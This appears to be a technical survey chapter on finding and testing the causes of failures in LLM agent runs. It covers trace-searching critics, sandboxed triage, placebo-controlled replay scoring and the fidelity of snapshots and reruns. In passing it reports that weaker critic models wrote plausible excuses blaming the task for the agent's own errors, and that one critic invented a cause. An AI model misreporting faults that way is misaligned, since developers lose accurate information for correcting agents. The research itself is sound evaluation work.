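The record of a long run may not fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *SAFARI* (2026), which like RAFFLES comes from Capital One, describes a critic that uses tools to search and read parts of the record instead of loading all of it. The critic keeps its findings in a short-term memory between searches. On the refund run, it might search for "30 euros", find steps 4 and 5, note that the rate was 15 percent, and then search for the source of that rate.

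The system improved on the best earlier results by 20 percent on Who&When and by 19 percent on part of TRAIL, a collection of real runs with errors marked by people. On TRAIL it used at most 25,000 tokens. Its precision, the share of reported faults that are correct, was still 0.58 when the fault lay at five times the length of the context window, where a critic that must load the whole record fails entirely. This figure does not count faults the system missed.

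These comparisons are with earlier methods, so they don't show how much the searching adds to a given model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives a closer comparison. It tests Sauron, a system that investigates a run through a series of limited queries, against two simpler critics that read each run in one or two calls. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the same part of TRAIL, Sauron's accuracy in locating errors was 0.18 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the better critic's. Sauron cost two to three times as much as the critics.

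That gain may not come from reading in pieces. In a separate test, Sauron read the full record instead of making limited queries. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of faults found, rose by 0.01, while the cost tripled. The limited queries saved money but didn't improve the verdicts. They saved less on TRAIL, because a critic may have to examine the entire run to rule out a type of error. In the refund run, a search for "policy" quickly finds the old document, but the critic has to search the whole run to establish that the agent never opened the current one.

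### Looking beyond the record

Some questions can't be answered from the record. In the refund run, for example, the record doesn't show whether the agent or the shop's search tool was at fault. A critic with access to the shop's systems could find out.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang studied this kind of access for agents that write software. Their system, AutoTriage, decides whether a task failed because of the agent or because of a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous instruction, an unreliable test or a broken environment. They tested three models as the critic, each with three levels of access: text only, read-only access to files, and a full sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the environment where the critic could run code and tests.

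In the refund case, the first critic would have to guess why the agent opened the old policy. The second could check whether the current policy was in the document store. The third could repeat the agent's search and see what came back, provided the store had not changed since.

The best combination was GPT-5.2 Codex with the full sandbox, which agreed with human judgements at a kappa of 0.833. Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

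κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to cases at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose two judges each blame the agent for 80 of 100 failures and the task for the other 20. By chance they would agree on 68 of the 100 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. A kappa of 0.833 would require agreement on about 95.

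Human judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.929, which in this example would mean agreeing on about 98 cases out of 100. AutoTriage's kappa with people is therefore 90 percent of the human figure, but it disagrees with them more than twice as often as they disagree among themselves. Kappa also doesn't measure who is right, since two judges with the same misconception would score 1. People don't always agree this closely, either. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of failures in long tasks, the kappa among human judges was only 0.61, while the kappa between people and the model judge was 0.84.

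Being able to run code helped some models more than others. It is most likely to help when the record does not show the relevant fact. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent whose changes to a program interfere with changes that the hidden tests make to it. The agent's transcript shows only an ordinary failure, so the critic needs the test system's own records to find the conflict.

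### Blaming the task

When the weaker models in the AutoTriage study misdiagnosed a failure, they tended to attribute it to the task when the agent was at fault. They wrote plausible justifications for the agent's actions instead of finding the cause.

Such excuses are hard to dismiss because tasks are often defective. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After repairs, the 19 agents they tested scored up to 12 percentage points higher. A critic that always blamed the agent would have been wrong about many of the earlier failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that an outdated test file or a missing permission can make a correct action look faulty.

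The bias matters most when a system learns from its own critic. Hu and colleagues point out that training on defective tasks as if the agent had erred teaches it the wrong lessons, so developers have good reason to remove those failures from the training data. But if the critic excuses the agent too readily, real mistakes are removed too, and the agent never learns from them. In the refund case, the critic might wrongly report that the search tool had hidden the current policy. The shop would then repair a working tool and discard the run, and the agent would keep opening the first policy it finds. If the same model serves as agent and critic, it may keep making such mistakes and excusing them.

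A diagnosis that attributes the failure to the task should also cite evidence, such as a search that didn't return the current policy. Saying only that the instructions were unclear is much less convincing, especially if other agents completed the task.

### A correction that nobody has tried

These methods can establish that an error happened and that later steps relied on it. To call the error decisive, a critic must also know how the run would have gone without it. FALAT, DeFA and RAFFLES all rely on a language model to predict the outcome of that hypothetical run.

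The prediction is fairly safe when the remaining work is mechanical. If an agent counted five films and left one out, the corrected count is six. The prediction is much less safe when the agent still has choices to make. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) analyses a run in which an airline agent tried to upgrade a customer's flights on a limited budget. At step 13, the agent left a 30-dollar insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it decided to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin for the whole reservation. It later proposed a split payment that the booking tool does not support, and kept retrying a gift card that had already failed.

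The analysis favours step 25 over step 13 as the cause, on the grounds that without the mistake at step 25, the two payment errors would have disappeared and the agent would have either accepted an upgrade over the budget or declined it cleanly. A check of the outcome might pass only one of those endings, and the agent might also have made some new mistake. The record doesn't show what would have happened, because it contains only what the agent did after choosing the forbidden upgrade. To find out, someone would have to correct step 25 and let the agent continue from there.

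## Testing an explanation by changing a step and rerunning

A rerun can show whether a correction would have saved a failed run. The tester restores everything to how it was just before the step the critic blames, makes the correction, and lets the agent continue. The agent might have passed the second time without the correction, so the test also needs runs in which the agent repeats its original action.

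### The procedure

1. Turn the explanation into a specific correction, which consists of a step number and an action to replace the agent's own. "The agent used an outdated policy" becomes "at step 2, open the policy now in force".
2. Restore the situation just before that step, including the files, the databases and everything the agent had read so far.
3. Carry out the replacement action and show the agent the result.
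4. Let the same agent continue by itself to the end, and check the outcome. Do this *k* times, starting from the restored situation each time.
5. Do the same *k* times with the agent's original action. This is the placebo replay.
6. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the correction's.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the difference causal repair:

*ρ*(*t*, *a*′) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

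Here *a*′ is the replacement action, *a*ₜ is what the agent originally did at step *t*, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* passes the check and 0 if it fails. Causal repair ranges from −100 to +100 percentage points. A negative value means the correction did harm.

The placebo has the same purpose as in a drug trial, where some patients get better whatever they take. An agent can also recover from a bad step on its own, and merely restarting it may change what it does next.

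### The refund run

Suppose the shop tests three corrections of the refund run, with *k* = 5.

| Correction | Passes with the correction | Passes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4: redo the arithmetic | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Step 2: open the current policy | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 5: refund 20 euros | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +100 |

The critic's explanation, an arithmetic mistake at step 4, fails the test, because redoing the sum changes nothing.

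When the agent opens the current policy, it passes four of five runs and makes a new mistake later in the fifth. With its original action, it passes once, because it happens to notice the date on the old policy and looks for a newer one. Without the placebo, the correction would have received credit for that recovery too.

The order to pay 20 euros scores highest, and its placebo never passes because the shop cannot take back a payment. Causal repair therefore favours the best single correction, which may not be at the decisive step. Canale and Soulis make this point about their own score with the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can save the run, and the score accepts both. Anyone looking for the decisive step should take the earliest correction that clearly helps, which in the shop example is the one at step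 2.

Five runs with the correction at step 2 and five without it are not many for judging whether the correction clearly helped. If it made no difference and five of the ten runs passed, at least four of those passes would still fall among the corrected runs about 10 percent of the time. With ten runs each way, the chance of the corrected runs getting at least eight of ten passes by luck would be about 1 percent.

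### What thirteen critics could repair

ReplayRCA, published in October 2026, applies this test to the critics. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, on tasks much like the refund example. An outdated policy may sit beside the current one, two customers may share a name, or a memo with a dull title may change the promised delivery dates. A program scores each finished run without using a language model, by comparing every refund, cancellation, stock change and e-mail with what the task required.

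Canale and Soulis wanted failures that the agent would not easily recover from on its own. They kept a failed task only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts. They then replayed the agent's own action at the first irreversible step and dropped any run in which the agent recovered in more than one in five replays. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

Thirteen models served as critics. Each saw the complete run and knew that it had failed, but not why. It had to name one step and one action to replace it. The critics could not send the agent advice. The test program deleted free-text fields such as "reason" and shortened e-mail text so that a critic could not hide a full solution in a message.

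Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at +51.3 points (95 percent interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3, which rose to +47.4 when the researchers let it reason for longer. None of the 78 pairwise differences between critics was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the critics' ranking means little and their general level is more informative. With a single action, good current critics can rescue about half of the failures from which these agents rarely recover.

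For five failures, no continuation passed with any critic. The average repair was only 13.4 points when the check had found at least three kinds of error in the final result, probably because one action cannot undo several separate mistakes. These results come from one simulated shop, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

Canale and Soulis also replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps. The agent then passed 27.7 percent of the time, even on these persistent failures. A useless change at a random step could therefore have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the runs.

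At the steps the critics chose, however, the agent's original action led to a pass only about 6 percent of the time. The rate is presumably higher at random steps because they often come before the mistake, which gives the agent another chance to avoid it, while a placebo at the right step repeats the mistake. The recovery rate to subtract therefore depends on the step, and using one rate for all steps would misjudge most corrections.

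Always blaming the last step works poorly here, although it beats many critics on some labelled collections. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step, but +28.1 when it had to correct the last step of every run and could choose only the action. The last step is sometimes the right one to correct. When critics could choose any step, they picked the last one 117 times, mostly when the agent had left out one final action, and 90 percent of those corrected runs passed.

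Critics that agreed with the others about where a run went wrong were not always the best at repairing it. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other critic, in 87 percent of the runs, but came eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 critics, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43. Canale and Soulis conclude that agreement and repair are different abilities, which may be true, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. When they split the 62 failures into random halves and ranked the critics by causal repair on each, the two rankings correlated at only 0.47. A repair ranking this unstable can't be expected to correlate much more strongly with any other measure. Corrections at the most popular step also scored higher on average than corrections elsewhere, at 48.1 points compared with 30.5.

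In one run of 44 steps, the score for a correction depended heavily on its details. The agent had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries. It got every refund right, but its e-mail to the customer at step 43 failed the check. Nine critics rewrote the e-mail, and their corrections had causal repair scores of +60 or +80. Two others sent the agent back at step 34 to look up a particular order, and their corrections scored +60. Another critic chose the same step but a different order, and that correction scored only +20.

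Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed the refund at step 42 and raised it from 2.66 to 12.26 euros. All five continuations failed. In the placebo reruns, which kept the original refund, three of five passed because the agent wrote the e-mail again and often wrote a better one. The causal repair was therefore −60. Without the placebo, the diagnosis would have looked merely unhelpful, but the changed refund had ruined a run that would probably have recovered. Gemini 3.8 Flash came fourth overall, so it is not a weak critic.

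A critic's average score over many failures is much steadier than its answer about a single failure. GPT-6 Luna, asked twice about the same 62 runs, averaged +37.1 the first time and +33.5 the second. But it named a different step in 26 percent of the runs, and its score on a single run changed by 21 points on average.

Canale and Soulis also had four of the critics watch the same runs live and step in at most once, before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse live than afterwards, while the other three showed no clear difference. A model that explains failures well is therefore not always good at preventing them.

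### Other ways of changing a run

Earlier methods also rerun agents from a changed step, but they change different things. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits the messages of an agent that coordinates others. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a patch written for the particular diagnosis. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries replacements for each step in turn. Schema, a framework by Feng and colleagues for tracing false claims, replaces the claims themselves.

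| Method | What it changes | What the researchers compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | The coordinating agent's plan or instructions | Two methods that work from the finished answer | 17.6 to 49.0 percent of reruns passed |
| REFLECT | A repair message at the suspected step | A placebo, and patches at wrong steps | Most accurate at finding the error on four benchmarks, among methods using the same critic |
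| CausalFlow | Any single step, with three replacements for each | Two methods that revise the whole answer | 42.7 percent of failures repaired |
| Schema | Claims that outside sources refute | The original failed run | 46.1 percent of failures repaired |

A long run often contains several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and mistakes, so in DoVer a critic gives one diagnosis per attempt. A model turns each diagnosis into an edited message, and the agents continue from that message three times. The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs pass. It counts as refuted if the agents follow the edited message but most of the runs still fail, with hardly any progress toward the goal.

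In one refuted case, the agents had to find the arrival time of a Florida train. The critic claimed that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. The edited message told the agent to open the file. It did so, and the run failed again. Looking up the file in the log would have shown, without a rerun, that the critic had invented this cause. A failed rerun is a less conclusive refutation when the run contains two fatal errors, because correcting one leaves the other in place.

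On the tasks from Who&When, the tests validated 27 of 171 diagnoses and refuted 31, but 105 were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the instructions in the edited message. One instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved PDF handling, edited messages rescued three of these runs, which shows that an inconclusive test can point to a missing tool.

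REFLECT uses the rerun to improve the diagnosis as well as to test it. If a patch turns the failure into a success, the critic uses the contrast between the two runs to revise its answer about where the error was. Lin and colleagues report the largest gains on runs with structured tool use.

Canale and Soulis write that none of the earlier replay methods they discuss, including REFLECT, reports a paired placebo. That seems too strong, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe placebo and wrong-step controls in REFLECT. But they note that the model's output was slightly more random in these controls than in the repairs, so the comparison is not exact.

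CausalFlow gives each step a responsibility score of 0 or 1:

*CRS*(*s*ᵢ) = max(*V*₁, *V*₂, *V*₃)

*V* is 1 if the run passes with that replacement and 0 if it doesn't, so one pass in three is enough to hold a step responsible. For programming tasks, the system runs the changed code and its tests. For questions that require web searches, a language model reads the changed run and predicts whether it would have passed. The paper is inconsistent on school mathematics, as its main text describes prediction and its appendix describes execution. At least 181 of the 555 repairs rest on predictions.

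Such predictions can't replace a rerun, but these were fairly accurate. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 predicted repairs by hand on each of the two web collections and found 91 and 86 percent of them correct.

A more worrying feature of CausalFlow is that its prompt for replacement steps contains the task's correct answer, along with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, a collection of difficult web questions on which CausalFlow had repaired 21.9 percent of failures. If the two figures are comparable, almost none of the repairs worked without the answer. A step may then look responsible only because it was a convenient place to insert the answer. A developer whose agent has failed a real customer also won't have the correct answer to include in the prompt.

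Schema has a better source for its corrections, because it checks the agent's claims against scientific literature and the web. It replaces only the claims that several independent sources refute. If the first set of corrections doesn't fix the run, it tries other sets until one works or it runs out of attempts. It repaired 33 of 68 failures in which the agent had found the right evidence but drawn the wrong answer from it, and 13 of 36 in which the agent had a fact wrong.

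### Passing by luck

Suppose an agent recovers by itself one time in five, as the refund agent does at step 2. A worthless correction would still meet DoVer's requirement of at least two successes in three runs about 10 percent of the time, and CausalFlow's requirement of at least one success in three 49 percent of the time. Schema tries new corrections until one succeeds, so each attempt raises the chance of a lucky pass. Placebo replays would show how many of the reported repairs passed by luck.

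In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish real repairs from lucky reruns, using 536 failures of three multi-agent systems. Starting the task over without guidance, for up to three attempts, fixed 6.90 percent of the failures. Asking the system to look for its own mistakes before each new attempt fixed 4.29 percent, and advice from a separate critic fixed 3.73 percent, so the explanations did no better than rerunning the task without them.

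Resuming from a chosen point in the recorded run worked much better. The method detects symptoms such as repeated actions or a violated instruction, returns to the suspicious step and adds advice suited to the symptom. A single attempt fixed 20.15 percent of the failures. Intervening at a random step, without evidence about the symptoms, fixed 3.73 percent, and intervening at the last step fixed 1.31 percent. Because the method chooses both the step and the advice, the experiment can't show which of them helped. The 20.15 percent figure also doesn't establish that the intervention caused the repairs, because the experiment didn't compare it with keeping the original action at the same step.

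Passing runs were just as unreliable. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 repetitions failed, so one pass after a correction is weak evidence that the correction works.

A rerun can also pass without fixing the failure. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the data, and the two methods that used explanations led the agents to admit that they couldn't tell. In an unguided rerun, the agents answered 30 percent, which was correct, but acknowledged that they had relied on general weather patterns. The outcome check counted this as a repair, although the agents still lacked the data. Placebo replays help estimate how often such guesses succeed, but a better check would also require evidence for the answer.

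*Before the Fall* compares how often an agent fails when it continues from a given point in a run with how often it fails when it starts from the beginning. If the two rates are about the same, nothing that happened up to that point made failure more likely. This was true of five of 25 natural failures. In 13 others, the agent's earlier steps had made failure more likely, and the remaining seven were too unstable to classify. In those five cases, the agent could hardly do the task to begin with, so a critic that has to name a step will blame one that did no damage.

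### Testing the reason

A successful correction supports the critic's choice of step, but the stated reason may still be false. A critic that wrongly attributes the error at step 2 to a misread percentage can still propose opening the current policy, and the correction scores +60. The critics in ReplayRCA had to write a short diagnosis along with their chosen step and proposed action, but the diagnosis had no effect on their score.

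A failed correction doesn't disprove the critic's explanation either. The critic may have identified the mistake but suggested a poor fix, or the agent may have been unable to carry out the correction, as in DoVer's inconclusive cases.

Testing an explanation requires changing the supposed cause and keeping everything else the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose this as a standard for claims that something in an agent's history made it fail. In their test, the same agent continues from the same restored state, with only the supposed cause changed in its history.

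Suppose the critic says that the refund agent opens the first policy in the list. The tester restores the situation before step 2, moves the current policy to the top, and lets the agent choose. Replacing the agent's action, as in the earlier tests, wouldn't test this explanation, because it removes the choice being explained. If the agent opens the current policy in nine of ten runs with the new order and in one of ten with the old order, the critic was right about the list. If the agent opens last year's policy regardless of the policy's position, the critic identified the right step but gave the wrong reason.

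Other reasons call for other changes, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four:

- **Repair the history.** If the critic claims that an earlier slip confused the agent, replace the slip with a correct entry.
- **Change the source.** If the agent supposedly trusted a figure because it had calculated it itself, present the same figure as coming from a tool or the customer.
- **Insert neutral text.** If a long, distracting conversation is to blame, replace it with something equally long but harmless.
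- **Plant the suspected error.** If an outdated number caused the failure, put one into a run that doesn't contain it and see whether the agent fails in the same way.

Changing only the apparent source of a claim can have a large effect. In an experiment cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Chen and colleagues gave models the same wrong claim, word for word, either as the model's own earlier thought or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was not presented as their own. A diagnosis of only "the agent repeated a false claim" would have missed that the agent was treating the claim as its own.

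The neutral text is also a useful control for methods that repair a run by adding a message. An edited instruction may work because it identifies the error, or because any new message causes the agent to redo its reasoning. Inserting neutral text of the same length at the same place would separate the two effects.

Editing the history is not enough when the agent has already changed something outside it. If the tester deletes the 30-euro payment from the refund agent's history, the customer still has the money, so the agent would continue from a situation that could not have arisen. The tester has to restart from a point before the payment or change the shop's records along with the history.

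### Counting the cost

Trying every step of a run is expensive. For an average ReplayRCA failure of 66 steps, five continuations with a correction and five with a placebo at each step come to

66 × (5 + 5) = 660 continuations,

and someone would also have to write 66 corrections. Testing the one step that a critic proposes takes 10 continuations. Even a critic that is often wrong is therefore worth asking, as long as its answer is treated as a proposal and the rerun decides.

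Checking the cited evidence first can save more reruns, because it rules out some proposals without any. If a correction then fails in all five reruns, the placebo is unnecessary because causal repair cannot be above zero.

These savings make it practical to test proposals from several critics. The 13 critics in ReplayRCA named fewer than three different steps per failure on average, and critics that name the same step can share a placebo, so testing all 13 proposals for a failure takes about 79 continuations. Choosing the most successful correction for each failure would have raised the share of passing continuations to 72.3 percent, from 55.8 percent for the best single critic. Part of that gain is luck, because the same five runs are used both to choose the correction and to measure its success. The chosen correction therefore needs to be retested on new runs before anyone relies on it.

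All these continuations must run in a copy of the agent's environment. Otherwise, the shop would pay a real customer each time it tested a refund. The copy must also match the original closely enough for the comparison to be valid.

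## Checking that a rerun reproduces the original conditions

A rerun with a correction tests an explanation only if the agent continues from the same situation as in the original run. If anything else has changed, that change may decide the outcome, and the correction will wrongly get the credit or blame.

### What has to be restored

Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide the situation into three parts. The outside world includes the files, databases and web pages that the agent's tools read or change. The running process is whatever the programs hold in memory, such as open files and the current position in a sequence of random numbers. The history is everything the agent has read and written so far.

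These parts must also be consistent with each other. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agents' workspaces, points out that some well-known coding agents undo changes to files without restoring the programs that were running. A still-running program may then have file contents in memory that are no longer on the disk.

Suppose a critic claims that the refund agent misread the customer's ticket at step 1. The tester restores the agent's history and the order database but uses the shop's live document store, from which an employee has since deleted last year's policy. The agent rereads the ticket, finds only the current policy, pays 20 euros and passes in all five replays. If the placebo replays ran before the deletion, most of them would have failed, so the misread ticket would look like the cause.

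Running the placebos after the deletion would expose this false cause, because they would pass too. But the true explanation would also fail its test. With only the current policy in the store, the agent passes whether or not anyone corrects step 2, so the causal repair is zero.

### Exact replay and replay in distribution

Computers usually take random numbers from a fixed sequence. A starting number, called the seed, selects the sequence, and each draw moves the program one place along it. To repeat a run exactly, a tester needs both the seed and the place the run had reached in the sequence.

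In an exact replay, the same actions lead to the same continuation, down to the last character. In a replay that matches only in distribution, single continuations may differ, but each possible result is as likely as it was from the original situation:

- exact: *τ*(restored) = *τ*(live)
- in distribution: *P*(*τ* | restored) = *P*(*τ* | live)

Here *τ* is the continuation. Checking a claim about a single run, such as "In that run, the agent would have paid 20 euros if it had opened the current policy," requires exact replay. For a claim about success rates, such as "Opening the current policy raises the success rate from 20 to 80 percent," a match in distribution is enough if there are enough runs to estimate both rates. Causal repair is a claim about success rates, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

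According to *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), restoring a complete snapshot and drawing new random numbers gives the right distribution. The snapshot has to include easily forgotten details, such as counters and the version of the search index. Running more replays doesn't make up for a missing piece, because averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026). The deleted policy, for example, shifts every rerun in the same direction.

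### Identical snapshots, different continuations

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether identical snapshots lead to identical continuations. They used 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for testing agents, and made its tools fail at random in 5 or 20 percent of calls. They replaced the language model with a fixed program that knew the right answers, to remove the model's own randomness. The table shows for how many of the 24 states the continuation differed from the live run.

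| How they reached the state | 5 percent tool failures | 20 percent tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Running everything again with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Restoring the snapshot in a new process with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Restoring the snapshot and the place in the random sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating the recorded steps from the beginning | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots were identical byte for byte, but they did not record how far the live run had moved along its random sequence. Suppose the sequence begins 0.62, 0.11, 0.85, 0.47, and a tool draws one number per call and fails if it is below 0.20. The live run has used two numbers by the time of the snapshot, so its next two calls draw 0.85 and 0.47 and succeed. The restored process starts the sequence again, draws 0.62 and 0.11, and fails on the second call.

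Every copy restored in this way starts at 0.62 and fails on the second call, so the copies agree with one another but differ from the live run. In the experiment, five copies of each snapshot agreed in 24 of 24 states at both failure rates. Someone who only compared copies would have concluded that the replay was exact. Finding the fault requires comparing a copy with the live run or with a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps, which uses up the same random numbers.

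The problem was not visible in the final score either, because the program retried failed calls until they worked and so got the same score in every state and condition. A language model that gets an error might try something else or give up, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether the differences would change a model's behaviour.

Starting from the wrong place in the random-number sequence may do little harm to a claim about success rates, since the restored runs differed from the live ones about as often as runs with unrelated random numbers would have. The shared seed is a bigger concern because all five copies run into the same tool failures and so can't be counted as independent trials.

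### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who tests an explanation by editing the agent's history to report a "replay certificate", a measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference when nobody has edited anything. The certificate has several requirements:

- It must match the claim, so a claim about one course of events needs exact agreement, while a claim about rates needs repeated runs and a stated margin.
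- The reference must be a separate run, because copies may share the same fault.
- The tester must set the required rate or margin before seeing the results.
- The measurement must use the same environment and model provider as the study itself.
- The tester must show that the check would notice a real difference.

They report that none of the replay methods they examined, including DoVer, REFLECT and CausalFlow, gives such a measurement. *Causal Agent Replay* comes closest, since it promises a measure of how often replayed actions match the originals, but gives no figure.

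Some work they do not discuss goes further. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action before the step they change and check that every observation matches the original byte for byte. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, studied what happens when a different model takes over a software-repair run halfway. She repeated 11,702 recorded commands to rebuild 708 starting points, and 99.99 percent of the return codes matched. A return code mostly shows whether a command succeeded, so the output can differ even when the codes match. But she also let the original model continue from each point, which measures how far a restored run departs from the original when nothing has changed.

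The evidence for the standard is still limited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshot experiment did not use a language model, and they acknowledge that restoring the random sequence does not prove that nothing else was missing. To count how many failure studies restore a running state, they had two language models read summaries of 41 papers. They have designed a larger experiment that would follow the standard but have not run it.

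### Reproducing 71 failures in AppWorld

AppWorld simulates everyday apps, including a phone, a payment service and a music player. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored its database files, the program at first kept using a database in its memory instead. It gave no error message, and only a check of the restored contents revealed the fault.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to reproduce all 71 failures in an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They reran the agent's recorded code without a language model, twice under each of two settings. The first setting used the declared seed and time limit, and the second also reset the random-number generator before every step. A run counted as reproduced if the printed text, the database changes and the test results all matched the archive both times.

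| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Text, databases and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Under the declared settings, 25 of the 29 mismatches began with a difference in the text about the expiry time of a login token, a code that an app issues at login and then accepts as proof of identity. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the code anyway, 24 of these 25 runs ended with the right databases and test results, and the other timed out. In the remaining four mismatches, the text and test results matched but the phone's database held different contents. With the generator reset, the exceptions were two differences in error messages and the run that timed out.

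The timing of the database copies also matters. Copying the databases after the grading program had run would have cut the number of reproduced runs from 68 to 58, because grading changed which database the copying program read. Reading the original database instead fixed all ten affected runs.

A mismatch in text therefore often left the final state intact, at least when the code could not react to it. A live agent might read the changed text and act differently. But a study that kept only the matching runs would lose most of the long failures, because only four of the 24 runs with at least 20 steps passed the full check under the declared settings.

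A rerun could also pass every check without reproducing the original conditions. One run with 20 logins passed both with the declared settings and with the generator reset, even though the app issued 20 different tokens in the first case and the same token every time in the second. The checks missed the difference because the printed text showed only the first token. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to create a playlist with the first token. The app created the playlist under the declared settings but refused with the generator reset, because logging out had cancelled the only token.

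A correction that used this token could pass in one reconstruction and fail in the other, although Liu and Lu tested no corrections. They studied one old version of AppWorld and do not claim that resetting the generator recreates what happened in 2024. Their results are for recorded code, and a live agent is harder to reproduce.

### Repeating runs when the model varies

Many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. Its answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0, where it should always choose the most likely next token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and that the result of one request can depend on which others are in the batch. Once a single token differs, everything after it may differ too.

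Gonuguntla's restored runs diverged from the originals even with the original model at temperature 0, in at least 90 percent of cases on one serving set-up and about half on another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 software-repair runs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of ten identical evaluations was used, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

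Comparing corrected runs with placebo replays still works, because causal repair needs only success rates. If both groups succeed with probability *p* and each has *k* runs, the typical chance difference between them is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*).

For *p* = 0.5, this is about 32 percentage points with five runs in each group and 10 points with 50. A precise comparison therefore takes many runs, and it gives only a rate. It also assumes that the outside world stays the same for both groups. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that results on live websites can depend on the time, the location and temporary changes on the server. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that sites may block automated visitors. Alternating corrected and placebo runs reduces the effect of gradual changes, but it cannot restore a page that has been removed.

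### Recorded responses

Another approach is to save what the model and tools returned and serve those responses again. SymTrace, the system that Luan and colleagues built for their study of repairs, restarts the agents and intercepts each call they make before the chosen step. It returns the saved response if the call matches the record and stops the replay if it doesn't. From the chosen step onwards, the model and tools run live.

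This method reproduced the original failure in 80.78 percent of attempts, compared with 67.97 percent for rerunning the whole task without guidance. Unguided reruns repaired only 6.90 percent of failures, so most of the unguided reruns that did not reproduce the original failure probably failed in some other way. A second failure is therefore weak evidence that the original cause is still there.

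SymTrace's advantage was about 10 percentage points when it could reuse only two or three recorded events, and about 26 points when it could reuse at least nine. In 71 percent of cases, it could reuse only two or three. SymTrace cannot control what happens after the chosen step. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request normally but returned a "too many requests" error for the new one.

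Saved responses also do not recreate a tool's effects. If the agent receives a recorded "refund issued" message, the restored shop still contains no refund for a later step to find. The responses also apply only while the agent repeats its recorded actions. When Gonuguntla let another model take over early in a run, only 3 to 8 percent of the later recorded states still applied.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets developers choose which calls to serve from the record and which to run live with new code. In all six of its test cases, which used simulated models, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one. In one case, an agent had used an order number as the amount of a refund. When every response came from the record, the repaired tool never ran, so the test could not detect the repair. The method can go wrong if a tool reads a clock or database outside the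 record, or if the developer forgets to mark a call that varies.

Recorded website traffic poses a similar problem. Timestamps and session codes change on every visit, so a new request no longer matches the saved one. *Weblica* (2026) describes rules for removing these details before matching requests.

### Simulated environments

Reruns that involve payments or other irreversible actions need imitation tools, which *Causal Agent Replay* uses in its demonstrations. For websites, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) provides ten artificial sites that respond identically whenever the agent repeats the same actions, though the model may still choose different actions. *Emergence WebVoyager* cautions that such sites lack the full complexity of real ones.

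A language model can also simulate the environment by generating the tools' replies. *EnvSimBench* (2026) checks such replies against programs that carry out the actions, which works only where such programs exist. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of these simulators, warns that a simulator that drifts during a run can mislead the agent. For instance, if a simulated shop omits an earlier payment from its records, a correct diagnosis may fail its test.

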